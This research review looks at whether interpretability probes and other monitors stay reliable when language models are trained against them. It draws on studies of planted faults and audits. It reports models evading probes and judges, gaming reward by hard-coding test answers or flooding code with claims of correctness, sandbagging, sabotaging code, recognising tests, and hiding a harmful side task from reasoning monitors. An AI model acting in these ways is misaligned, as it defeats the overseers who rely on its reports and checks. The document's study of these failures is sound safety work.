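A refitted probe can detect harmfulness equally well whether or not the fix worked. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports training two models against harmfulness probes. Both models had readily complied with harmful requests. Training against a frozen probe failed, as described earlier, leaving harmfulness above 0.40 on an automated judge's scale of 0 to 1. Training against a probe updated after every step worked. When Fel and colleagues repeated this training on the Llama model, harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.19. Yet a new linear probe on that model had an AUC of 0.90 after both the failed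 fix and the successful one, compared with 0.89 before any training. A high AUC was therefore almost no evidence that the fix had worked, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The AUCs were so similar because the researchers tested the new probes on harmful and harmless answers from an existing dataset, which the trained model read but had not written. A model can recognise harmful text without tending to produce it. In one case the trained model answered a dangerous request with a harmless recipe, and a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

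The choice of test data matters too. After the same researchers trained Qwen3-14B to be more honest, new probes still separated lies the model had been instructed to tell from honest answers, with an AUC of 0.98–0.99. On a benchmark of lies told under pressure, which the researchers had used to measure the improvement in honesty, new probes reached only 0.69–0.72. The probe for the untrained model had scored 0.73, so training had done little damage, but probes had been poor at detecting these lies even before training.

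A fault may remain even if a new probe fails to detect it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes training that made a model's activations more similar to a reconstruction of them. This removed whatever the probe could not recover, and newly trained probes also lost accuracy. Removing information from a layer this way makes the model harder to check and is not evidence that it behaves better.

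### Controls for a refitted probe

A new probe can also score well by accident if it is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in a small set of examples. To check for this, researchers often run a *control task*, in which they train the same kind of probe on shuffled labels. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies this check to a model that controls robots. The researchers trained larger and larger probes to read how close the robot was to finishing its task, and compared them with probes trained on shuffled labels. If extra capacity helps much more with the real labels, the activations probably contain information about the robot's progress.

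This comparison matters most when labelled examples are scarce. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) fitted a probe to detect whether the researchers had interfered with a model's activations, and it was right on 95.8% of 48 test examples. If the examples are independent, a probe that guessed at random would score at least 62% about one time in 20. A score of 60% would therefore be weak evidence that a probe works, but 95.8% is clearly better than chance.

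A probe may also separate faulty answers from sound ones only by their vocabulary, because activations carry information about the text a model is reading. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares its probes with a text-only classifier for this reason. It cites earlier work in which probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple word counts did as well as those probes, and both failed on new kinds of text.

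Neither control helps if the labels fit two properties equally well. When a model follows an instruction to answer truthfully, the true answer is also the answer it was told to give, so a probe fitted to such examples could learn either property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a case where a frozen probe and a refitted one both scored perfectly on held-out examples of this kind. On trials where the true answer differed from the instructed one, the frozen probe had an AUC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, which means the refitted probe ranked nearly everything backwards despite its perfect held-out score.

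### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that some information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, makes this point about probes and several other ways of decoding activations, including tools that describe them in words. To learn whether the model uses the information, a developer needs a causal test, which changes the information and measures the effect on the output. In the CV-screening model mentioned earlier, the developer could replace the component of one applicant's activations along the gender direction with another applicant's. If the score stays the same over many swaps, the model isn't using that direction to decide, though it could still be using gender encoded elsewhere.

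Fel and colleagues' work on image models shows why this test is needed. They trained a model to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which every land bird appeared over land and every water bird over water. With ordinary training, the model got only 51.6% right on the hardest combination of bird and background. Penalizing it for relying on the background raised this to 93–97.7%. Under some of these penalties, the original probe could still read the background almost perfectly. Under the penalties that gave the best accuracy, neither the original probe nor a new nonlinear one could read it. Both groups of models had largely stopped relying on the background, but a developer checking with a probe would have passed only the second group.

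A probe's weights may also be the wrong direction to use in a causal test, because they are tuned to separate two classes, and the best direction for that can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. With the image model's encoder held fixed, Fel and colleagues got about 80% accuracy on the hardest combination when they penalised reliance on a probe's direction, and about 90% when they penalised reliance on the difference between the two classes' mean activations.

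### Where the labelled faults come from

Refitting a detector requires labelled examples of the fault, and a successful fix makes them rare. If 1% of a model's answers are still faulty, a developer who wants 100 faulty examples has to label about 10,000 answers. Searching with the old detector would be quicker, but would find only the faults it still catches.

Most researchers avoid this problem by reusing old examples. Fel and colleagues ran the original model's cheating transcripts through the trained one, and the harmfulness study used the same labelled answers throughout. This is a fair test of whether the encoding has changed. But Wong and colleagues found with coding that a model trained against a detector may learn to write different faults, and old transcripts can't show whether a new probe would catch those.

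A probe can sometimes detect a fault without being trained on examples of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) fitted probes on pairs of texts built around general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes detected when a planted backdoor had been triggered, with an AUC above 0.99. This is promising for rare faults, though a planted backdoor may be easier to detect than a fault that survived a fix.

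### Refitting while training continues

Refitting detectors during training is more controversial, because Nanda worries that it makes a model's internals unreadable. One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replied that Nanda had given no clear argument for this. In the commenter's view, a model that has moved a concept to a new linear direction once may well do so again, but that is no reason to expect it to switch to an encoding that linear probes can't read. Nanda answered that repeated refitting would "eventually break your ability to probe".

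Two studies have since tested this, and the results on language models mostly support the commenter. In the harmfulness study, the researchers updated the probe after each of 50 training steps. The probe's direction turned by as much as 90 degrees, yet new linear probes on the finished models had AUCs of 0.85–0.90, close to the original 0.88–0.89. Some later layers became harder to probe when the researchers trained a new probe from scratch at every step. Fel and colleagues continued one run for 400 updates. By then the original probe had an AUC of 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones, but refitted linear probes scored 0.83–0.87. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02–0.04 higher, so there was little sign that training had moved the concept into a nonlinear form.

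Nanda's worry did come true in a much smaller network, which Fel and colleagues built to predict an outcome from several inputs, one of which they designated as unwanted. They deleted the directions that encoded this input and recalculated those directions at regular intervals. When they recalculated every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear encoding in between, and a linear probe could account for at least 90% of the variation in the unwanted input. When they recalculated every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe could account for at most 1.4%, but a nonlinear probe could account for 99%. The network's 80% accuracy showed that it was still using the input, since it could have reached only about 65% without it.

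This was a single run of a toy model, but it suggests that frequent refitting is most dangerous when the fault improves performance in training. The toy network needed the unwanted input to do its task well. The harmfulness training didn't reward harmful answers, so models could stop giving them without losing reward. Cheating on coding tests is more like the toy case because it earns reward. A developer who refits probes during that kind of training should at least check the final model with a nonlinear probe.

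### Degrees of separation

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that held-out detectors vary in how independent they are, because they may make the same mistakes as the detector used in training. The table orders the options from least to most separate.

| What differs from the training detector | Errors the new detector can avoid | Errors the two may still share |
|---|---|---|
| The data used to fit it | Accidents of one set of examples | Any change in encoding that affects similar probes |
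| The layer it reads | Changes confined to one layer | Changes that spread across layers |
| The kind of probe | A concept moved into nonlinear form | Mistakes in the labels, or a concept missing from the layer |
| The method, such as questioning a reader model | Reliance on one predefined property | Faults that leave little trace in the activations |
| The kind of evidence, such as test results or human reading | Errors in reading activations | Disguises in the text |

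Wehner and Fritz's held-out toxicity probes belong in the top row, since they differed from the training probes only in their data. Moving a probe to another layer does not reliably make it independent. When Fel and colleagues penalised harmfulness at layer 19 with the gradient passing through the probe, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient changed the earlier layers too. Another layer did help in the bird classifier. After LEACE erased the background at one layer, a new linear probe there had an AUC of only 0.59, but linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. A nonlinear probe at the erased layer scored above 0.98.

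A second test can be nearly useless if it shares the first test's errors. In MacDermott's example, there are 1,000 models, 100 of them aligned, and a test that is right 90% of the time. Suppose the developer adds a second test with the same accuracy and keeps only the models that pass both.

| Second test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
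|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Independent of the first | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| A duplicate of the first | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Passed by half the misaligned models that passed the first | 81 | 45 | 64% |

The second test catches 90% of all misaligned models in each of the last three rows, so the developer can't tell from its accuracy alone which row applies. The developer needs to know how often it catches the misaligned models that the first test missed. If it misses half of them, a pass on the second test has a strength of 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5) instead of 9.

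Adding more probes may not help either. If those 45 misaligned models would pass any probe, the chance that a passing model is aligned can never exceed 67%.

The effect is larger if the developer trained against the first test and every model now passes it. With an independent second test, a model that passes would still have a 50% chance of being aligned. But if training has also taught half of the misaligned models to pass the second test, 450 of them will pass along with 90 aligned models, and the chance falls to 17%.

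### Cheap tools for training and costly ones for testing

In an essay for Goodfire, McGrath proposed dividing interpretability tools between training and pre-release testing according to how much compute they need. Tools used in training have to run many times with limited compute, so McGrath suggested sparse autoencoders and other methods that break a model into parts. A single thorough examination before release can use far more compute, so McGrath would reserve activation oracles and interpretability agents for it. Interpretability agents are AI systems that use interpretability tools to investigate a model over a long period.

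A developer can ask an activation oracle plain-language questions about another model's activations, such as what that model is trying to do. Unlike with a probe, the developer doesn't have to choose a property and collect labelled examples of it first. The oracle can in principle also read encodings that a linear probe would miss. McGrath is more hopeful about using such tools as a test because of this flexibility. In a footnote, McGrath adds that the most successful interpretability tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts. If training leads a model to use representations that violate this assumption, all of those tools could fail together.

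An oracle can also go wrong in ways that a probe can't. Fel and colleagues warn that its answers may reflect information stored in the oracle instead of what the other model represents. A developer could test for this by asking the same question with activations from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't come from the activations.

Independence also helps little if the held-out tool is weak. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments with planted quirks, a pass from the activation oracle had a strength of about 1.7 at best. Even if the oracle's errors were independent of those of the tool used in training, such a pass would raise a developer's confidence from 50% to only 63%. Nanda thinks oracles might still work when probes fail, but said in February 2026 that nobody yet knew whether training against a probe would break oracles.

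### When two detectors disagree

A 2026 student experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret a reading from a detector kept out of training. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice science questions in which the user always suggested a wrong answer. The model earned a point for answering correctly and lost up to a point for deferring to the user, as scored by a language model that read its answer. The detector was a persona vector for sycophancy.

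On 200 new questions, the judge's deference score fell by 4.4 points out of 100 in one run and 7.5 in another, but the reading along the persona vector rose in both. That reading did not change significantly in a model rewarded only for correct answers, so the penalty seems to have caused the rise. When the original model was run on the same new answers, it gave almost the same reading as the trained model. The student concluded that the rise came from what the trained model wrote and not from a change in how it encoded the text.

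The disagreement between the judge and the persona vector was a good reason to read the answers, but it couldn't show which of them was right. The penalty might have hidden sycophancy from the judge that the vector still detected. But the trained models also answered 5 and 8 percentage points more questions correctly, and since the user was always wrong, that is some evidence that they deferred less. The rise along the vector was also small, at about a tenth of the standard deviation between answers. The two may also have measured different things, since the vector came from prompts that asked for flattery and agreement in general, while the judge looked for deference to one stated belief.

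The student then added the vector's reading to the penalty, so the vector was no longer a held-out detector. The reading fell by more than one standard deviation, but the judge's score no longer improved significantly. About a quarter of the fall came from a change in how the model processed the same text. The student had weighted the two penalties equally, which in practice made the vector's reading the easier of the two to reduce, so a different balance might have worked better.

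### Training against one detector and measuring the rest

The direct way to find out which detectors fail together is to train a model against one and measure the others. A reader of *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposed doing this with a public set of models that have planted faults. After the training, researchers would measure how much the faulty behaviour had declined and how much worse the other detectors had become at catching what remained.

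The closest experiment so far is Aether Research's *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems where it could cheat by hard-coding the answers to a visible test. They penalised it with one detector at a time and tracked six. Four were language-model judges, using either a weak or a strong model that saw either the code alone or the code and the reasoning. The other two were probes, one for deception in general and one for cheating on these problems. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so any loss in their accuracy came from changes in the text.

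The researchers separated two kinds of failure that a single accuracy figure can hide. A model *evades* a detector if its cheats score lower than before, so that they slip under the old threshold. A detector *degrades* if it gets worse at telling cheats from honest answers. To measure degradation they used

**d′ = (mean score of cheats − mean score of honest answers) / standard deviation of the scores**

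If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a d′ of 0 corresponds to an AUC of 0.5 and a d′ of 3.75 to an AUC of 0.996.

Some detectors that the model had never trained against also got worse. Training against a probe made all the judges worse at spotting cheats. It may have hurt them more than it hurt the other probe, but the uncertainty was large. Training against the weak judges made the probes worse. Training against a strong judge made most of the other detectors better, and the model rarely fooled the strong judges. Using a different kind of detector therefore did not guarantee an independent check, and the quality of the detector used in training seemed to matter at least as much.

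In one run against a weak judge, the model learned to state hundreds of times that its code was perfect. Weak judges stopped rating its cheating as suspicious. Strong judges still did, but they began to rate its honest code as suspicious too, because it contained the same claims. One strong judge's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.81. The probes gave high scores to everything and no longer separated honest code from cheating code.

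Evasion seemed to spread between detectors more readily than degradation did. If that holds, developers could often make a held-out detector usable again by setting a new threshold after training, given enough labelled answers from the new model. The experiment covered one small model, one task and a few dozen runs, and the researchers say they couldn't have predicted beforehand whether training against a probe would help or harm the judges. Aether plans to test some of the interpretability tools that AI companies use in their own evaluations.

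The detectors that failed tended to decline gradually, so a developer who checks the held-out ones several times during training is more likely to notice the decline. But any detector that leads the developer to stop or change a run has helped choose the final model, so it makes sense to save at least one to use only once, at the end.

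## Testing the check on models with known faults

To judge how much a pass proves, a developer needs to know how often models that are still faulty after the same kind of fix pass the check. This is rarely measurable with natural faults, because nobody knows for certain which repaired models still have them. Researchers can instead plant a fault in a model, which is then called a *model organism*. They apply the fix, use another method to find out whether the fault remains, and compare the answer with the tool's result.

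### A protocol with a sham fix

A full test would go as follows:

1. Plant the fault in many copies of a model, using several training methods and several strengths of fault. Keep some clean copies.
2. Confirm the fault from behaviour. The researchers know what triggers it, so they can test on exactly the right prompts.
3. Write down the tool's pass mark, and the rate of misbehaviour below which the fault counts as gone.
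4. Apply the real fix to most of the faulty copies and to the clean ones, using the tool just as developers would in practice. Give some faulty copies a sham fix and leave others untouched.
5. Measure behaviour again on the trigger prompts, without looking at the tool's scores.
6. Give all the models, under random labels, to people who don't know which is which, and have them run the tool.
7. Reveal the labels and count the passes in each group.

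The sham fix uses the same amount of training but omits the part that could remove the fault. If the real fix subtracts a probe's score from the reward, the sham could subtract the same scores, shuffled among the responses.

| Group | What its pass rate measures |
|---|---|
| Faulty, untouched | How often the tool misses the fault before any fix |
| Faulty, sham fix | Whether further training alone makes the tool miss it |
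| Faulty, real fix, fault remains | P(pass \| not fixed) for this fix |
| Faulty, real fix, fault gone | P(pass \| fixed) for this fix |
| Clean, real fix | Whether the fix itself sets off false alarms |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests the tool on four groups of 20 models. The models that pass are 19 of those successfully repaired, 1 of the untouched faulty models, 3 of those given a sham fix, and 9 of those the real fix failed to repair. If the developer had validated the tool only on untouched faulty models, they would conclude that a repaired model is 19 times as likely to pass as a faulty one. After this fix, a repaired model is only about twice as likely to pass as one that is still faulty.

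No published test appears to combine all these steps, but researchers have used most of them separately. For step 5, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes how to check the judge of behaviour before relying on it. The judge scored a known misaligned text 0 out of 100 for alignment and a known aligned text 95. It rated none of 400 answers from the untouched model as misaligned.

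An exercise at the UK AI Security Institute shows why the clean copies matter. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which proved they were capable of doing better. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours examining the models with transcripts, prompts and deception probes, and classified only one of the five correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and passed one of the two faulty ones. The probes correctly flagged one faulty model, but the distracting habits also triggered them. With a further 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

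### How many models the test needs

If unfixed models pass with probability *p*, and the models are independent, the chance that none of *n* unfixed models passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Known failures tested, none of which passes | 95% upper bound on the false-pass rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
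| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A check that catches all 20 known failures could still have a false-pass rate as high as 14%. If fixed models pass 95% of the time, a fixed model could be as little as 6.8 times as likely to pass as a faulty one. A pass would then raise a developer's confidence that the fix worked from 50% to 87%. If one of the 20 faulty models passed, the upper bound on the false-pass rate would rise to 22%.

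The test's sample size is the number of failed fixes, not the number of planted faults. If a fix works 80% of the time, a developer has to try it on about 100 models to get 20 failures. Shortening the fix would produce more failures, but those models would have trained against the tool for less time, so the tool would probably miss their faults less often than it would after a full-length fix.

The models also have to differ in ways that affect the tool's results. If the 20 failures consist of four faults with five training runs each, and the runs for each fault behave alike, the developer effectively has four results and the upper bound is 53%. Szablewski and colleagues retrained one family of planted quirks with the training data in a different order. This changed the tools' scores much less than switching training methods had. Developers should therefore add more faults and more ways of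 planting them before they add more random seeds.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws (2026)* points out that an auditor who knows what share of failures an audit catches can correct the count for those it misses, but without that share can only put a bound on the total. The paper also notes that if audits catch a smaller share of failures as models grow, the audited result can stay flat while true alignment falls. A false-pass rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's.

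### The hidden-objective audit

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers taught the model that reward models, the networks that score answers during training, have 52 flaws, all of them invented. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even for an omelette. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide its reasons. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

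Four teams who didn't know how the researchers had trained the model tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which was the only team without access to the training data, failed.

One researcher on the best-performing team needed just 90 minutes to find the model's fault, by searching sparse autoencoder features and finding one that was active on the documents about reward-model flaws. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning worked equally well. In a second test, the autoencoder revealed something that this kind of search missed. Searching with a chocolate omelette recipe returns only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model flaws. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

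### Natural language autoencoders on the same model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to this model in 2026 to see whether an auditor could succeed without the training data. Their tool, a *natural language autoencoder*, is a pair of language models. One describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close match. The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original study. (AI auditors can lose their blindness simply by training on published papers.)

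According to *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)*, the agent found the planted motive in 12–15% of audits with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when the agent had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases.

The absolute rate may be inflated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer close to where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. An auditor facing an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from activations, because the old rules had undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded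 by hand, then applied them unchanged to every audit.

A rate of 12–15%, compared with less than 3%, is a large improvement for discovering an unknown motive, but the tool is still weak as a check. If an audit that finds nothing counts as a pass, the pass has a strength of at most 1.18 and raises confidence from 50% to 54%. A developer checking a particular fix should do better, because they know which fault to look for. The rates also come from repeated audits of one model, so they are weak evidence of how the tool would perform on other faults.

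The tool can get worse with further training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested versions of the tool for Qwen3-8B on questions with known answers. In one test, the auditor had to judge whether a misleading mark beside a wrong option had caused the model's mistake. The researchers knew the answer because they had rerun the question without the mark. All the test scores rose over the first 100 rounds of training, but some later fell even as the tool got better at rebuilding activations. Rewarding true statements reduced false ones, but doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, so the researchers did it only in the last 50 rounds. A developer who retrains such a tool would therefore need to repeat the planted-fault test.

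### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

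With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It used a second model to write many openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of as a chat.

Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, which directly penalised confessions, the same tools made the agent slightly less successful than it was with chat alone. Those models had been trained to resist prompts that drew out confessions, but not to resist the interpretability tools.

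Some failures came from how the agent used the tools. One model hard-coded the answers to programming tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for programming problems and their input formats, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A planted-fault test should therefore use the same people or agents that will run the real check.

AuditBench and the hidden-objective audits measure how often tools miss faults in models that no one had tried to fix. The tools could miss faults more often after an attempted fix.

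### Faults that are too easy or too hard to read

Planted faults can be easier to read than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared the activations of 33 model organisms with those of their original models on the first few words of unrelated web text. An AI agent that could see the differences was more than twice as good as chat-only agents at identifying what the researchers had trained into a model, and over 30 times better on the details. The researchers suspect that the models had overfitted to training examples on a single theme. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace.

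In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, however, mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make quirks harder to read. It lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Planting the quirk during the model's original preference training, instead of afterwards, lowered accuracy more clearly. The oracle identified only 10.8% of those quirks, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. Faults that arise in ordinary training may be more like the quirks planted during preference training.

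Planted faults can also be unrealistically hard to read if planting them damages the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 models that had hidden decision rules, using a gentler method. The more a model's general knowledge and conversation improved, the more the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely next words, improved at recovering its rule. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tool can fail on a planted fault because the model is damaged. The paper recommends testing the general abilities of a model with a planted fault and averaging its weights with the original model's to undo some of the damage.

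Developers can also overfit a tool to planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues sensibly set aside 12 of their 56 models for tuning tools, but one of the two results they showcase comes from those 12. In a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the sparse autoencoder raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Because the researchers had tuned their tools on that model, the result may overstate how well the autoencoder would work on a new one. Developers can avoid this by keeping some faults, and preferably some methods of planting them, out of all tuning.

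### When behaviour is the better judge

Often a developer can skip the tool and look at what the repaired model does. This works best if the fault is visible in the model's output, someone can verify it, and it happens often enough to turn up in a sample. Cheating on coding tests meets all three, since a program can count how often the model overwrites the tests. That count also stays valid after the model is trained against a probe, while the probe's score may not.

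The formula for the upper bound works for prompts too. If a model misbehaves on none of 300 independent prompts, its true rate on such prompts is probably below 1%, and 3,000 clean results lower the bound to 0.1%. That may not be low enough, because a model that handles a million requests a day could still misbehave 1,000 times a day. For faults this rare, reading the model's activations may be the only practical way to detect them, even if it is less reliable than testing prompts.

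The prompts should cover situations like the ones where the model learned the fault. *AI Safety at the Frontier (2026)*, a digest of research papers, describes three fixes for misalignment that spreads from narrow training data. All three suppressed the misalignment on the standard test, but it returned when prompts resembled the original bad data. New scenarios are also useful once an old test has become easy. In July 2026, after reporting substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, Anthropic tried new simulated deployments and found models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

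Long tasks can expose faults that short questions miss. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who didn't know which models were which read the agent's reports and a selection of transcripts, and identified all five correctly within two hours. Most of the incriminating examples came from coding tasks in which the model could run commands and edit files.

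The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they barely changed averages taken over thousands of conversations. A pass mark for a rare but serious fault should therefore depend on the worst conversations as well as the average. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Even catching all three leaves an upper bound of 63% on the false-pass rate.

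Developers can use deployment data even before they release a model. Treutlein and colleagues took transcripts of real coding sessions, removed one of the assistant's turns and had the new model write it. The prompts are as realistic as possible, although the new model hasn't shaped the earlier conversation. After release, developers can sample the model's own conversations, subject to users' privacy, and find situations that nobody thought to test.

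### When the model recognises a test

Good behaviour on a test is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests. These signs appeared in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned a test in its output. They also appeared on 26% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them for training.

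Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the tool's readings changed as expected. The readings rose when the researchers steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged in all 11 tests. But the percentages are not reliable in absolute terms. In the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned a test more often than the tool detected recognition, partly because the researchers read only 50 tokens from each long transcript.

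The effect of test recognition depends on which prompts the model recognises. Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a random 26% of 300 prompts. The other 222 prompts still test for the fault, so 300 clean results put an upper bound of about 1.3% on the fault rate, instead of 1%. But if the model recognises nearly every prompt that would have exposed the fault, clean results are almost no evidence that the fault is gone, and adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help.

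Recognising a test doesn't show that a model would have behaved worse in real use, but it does make a clean result harder to rely on. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought that test recognition might have weakened the results, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested both whether models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use.

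An interpretability tool can help developers make tests more realistic, but using it this way can make it less reliable as a check. If developers rewrite a test until the autoencoder no longer detects that the model recognises it, they may end up with prompts on which the model still recognises the test and the autoencoder misses it. Here too, planted faults could show whether the fix worked, without relying on the autoencoder. Treutlein and colleagues suggest training saboteur models that behave well whenever they notice a test. If the rewritten tests catch more of these saboteurs than the old ones did, the rewriting has worked.

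## Should interpretability be kept out of training?

If developers never train on a tool, they put no direct pressure on the model to evade it. Some researchers therefore want developers to keep every interpretability tool out of training. Others think this would rule out useful fixes to protect tests that barely work yet. Almost everyone in the dispute wants developers to hold back some detector for the final check. They disagree about which one, and about who has to prove what before a developer trains on the rest.

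### The most forbidden technique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes his conclusion: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the argument into a rule. A model produces an output X by some method M, and developers use a technique T to learn what M is. Under his rule, they may train on X but never on M or T. Mowshowitz called training on T "the most forbidden technique", because developers use T to find out whether a model is misbehaving.

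Yudkowsky's argument shows that there is a downside but not how large it is. "Partly" could mean that training mostly improves a model's thoughts or that it mostly hides the bad ones, and experiments have produced both results. Gemma learned to correct false claims when researchers used probes to reward it for doing so, while models trained against a weak lie detector learned to tell lies that the detector missed. A complete ban needs a further reason, for instance that developers can't tell in advance which result they will get.

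A defender of the ban also has to explain why training on human or automated ratings of a model's answers is acceptable. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks it isn't, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to see. He would prefer to use a deep understanding of a model's internals to write the right aims directly into it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* replies that training on ratings has so far produced models that are mostly helpful and honest, and that writing aims into a network looks intractable. If that reply is right, some training on imperfect measures is worthwhile, and defenders of the ban need an objection that applies specifically to training on internals.

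### Interpretability as a test set

Amodei considers a model's internals special because ordinary alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, don't target them directly. He compares those methods, which might teach a model only to appear aligned, to a training set, and interpretability to a test set. He draws two rules from this. Developers should be "very hesitant" to train production models on features or circuits (groups of features that work together). They also shouldn't consult the tool too often in one run when deciding what to change, because each reading leaks a little information about the test into training. Both rules are for high-stakes production models, so researchers could still experiment on others.

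Amodei expects the second leak to be much slower than the first. A simple bound shows how far we can trust that expectation. Suppose that for any training plan fixed in advance, the chance of ending up with a faulty model that passes is at most 1 in 1,000. A developer who tries up to ten such plans and stops at the first pass has at most a 1% chance of accepting a faulty model. But if the developer can change the plan after every pass or fail, ten readings allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans, and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and real developers would leak far less, but it still makes sense to limit in advance how a reading can change the training run.

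Beren Millidge, another researcher whom *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites, suggests scrutinizing a model more closely the more rounds of fine-tuning it has had. He compares this to the corrections statisticians make when they run many tests. He also suggests reserving some tools that developers never train against, and abandoning the training run if any of them is triggered.

Amodei's rules don't protect a tool from representation drift. Taufeeque and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, to train models on a coding task where hard-coding the answer earned the most reward. The AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, although a probe fitted to that kind of cheating still detected it perfectly.

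### The last place to look

Bronson Schoen gave another reason for treating internals differently, in a comment on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. If developers train on behaviour, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence, but they can still check the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If they train on that too, they can still check the activations. Once they have trained on the activations, they have no earlier stage to check, and a clean reading may mean only that the fault is hidden.

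There are signs that written reasoning is already becoming less informative. OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks while penalising it whenever a monitor detected cheating in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. The monitor couldn't see the model's actions, which, as Josh Levy pointed out, may have made hiding the intention easier than solving the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a model had to complete a harmful side task without being noticed. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6.

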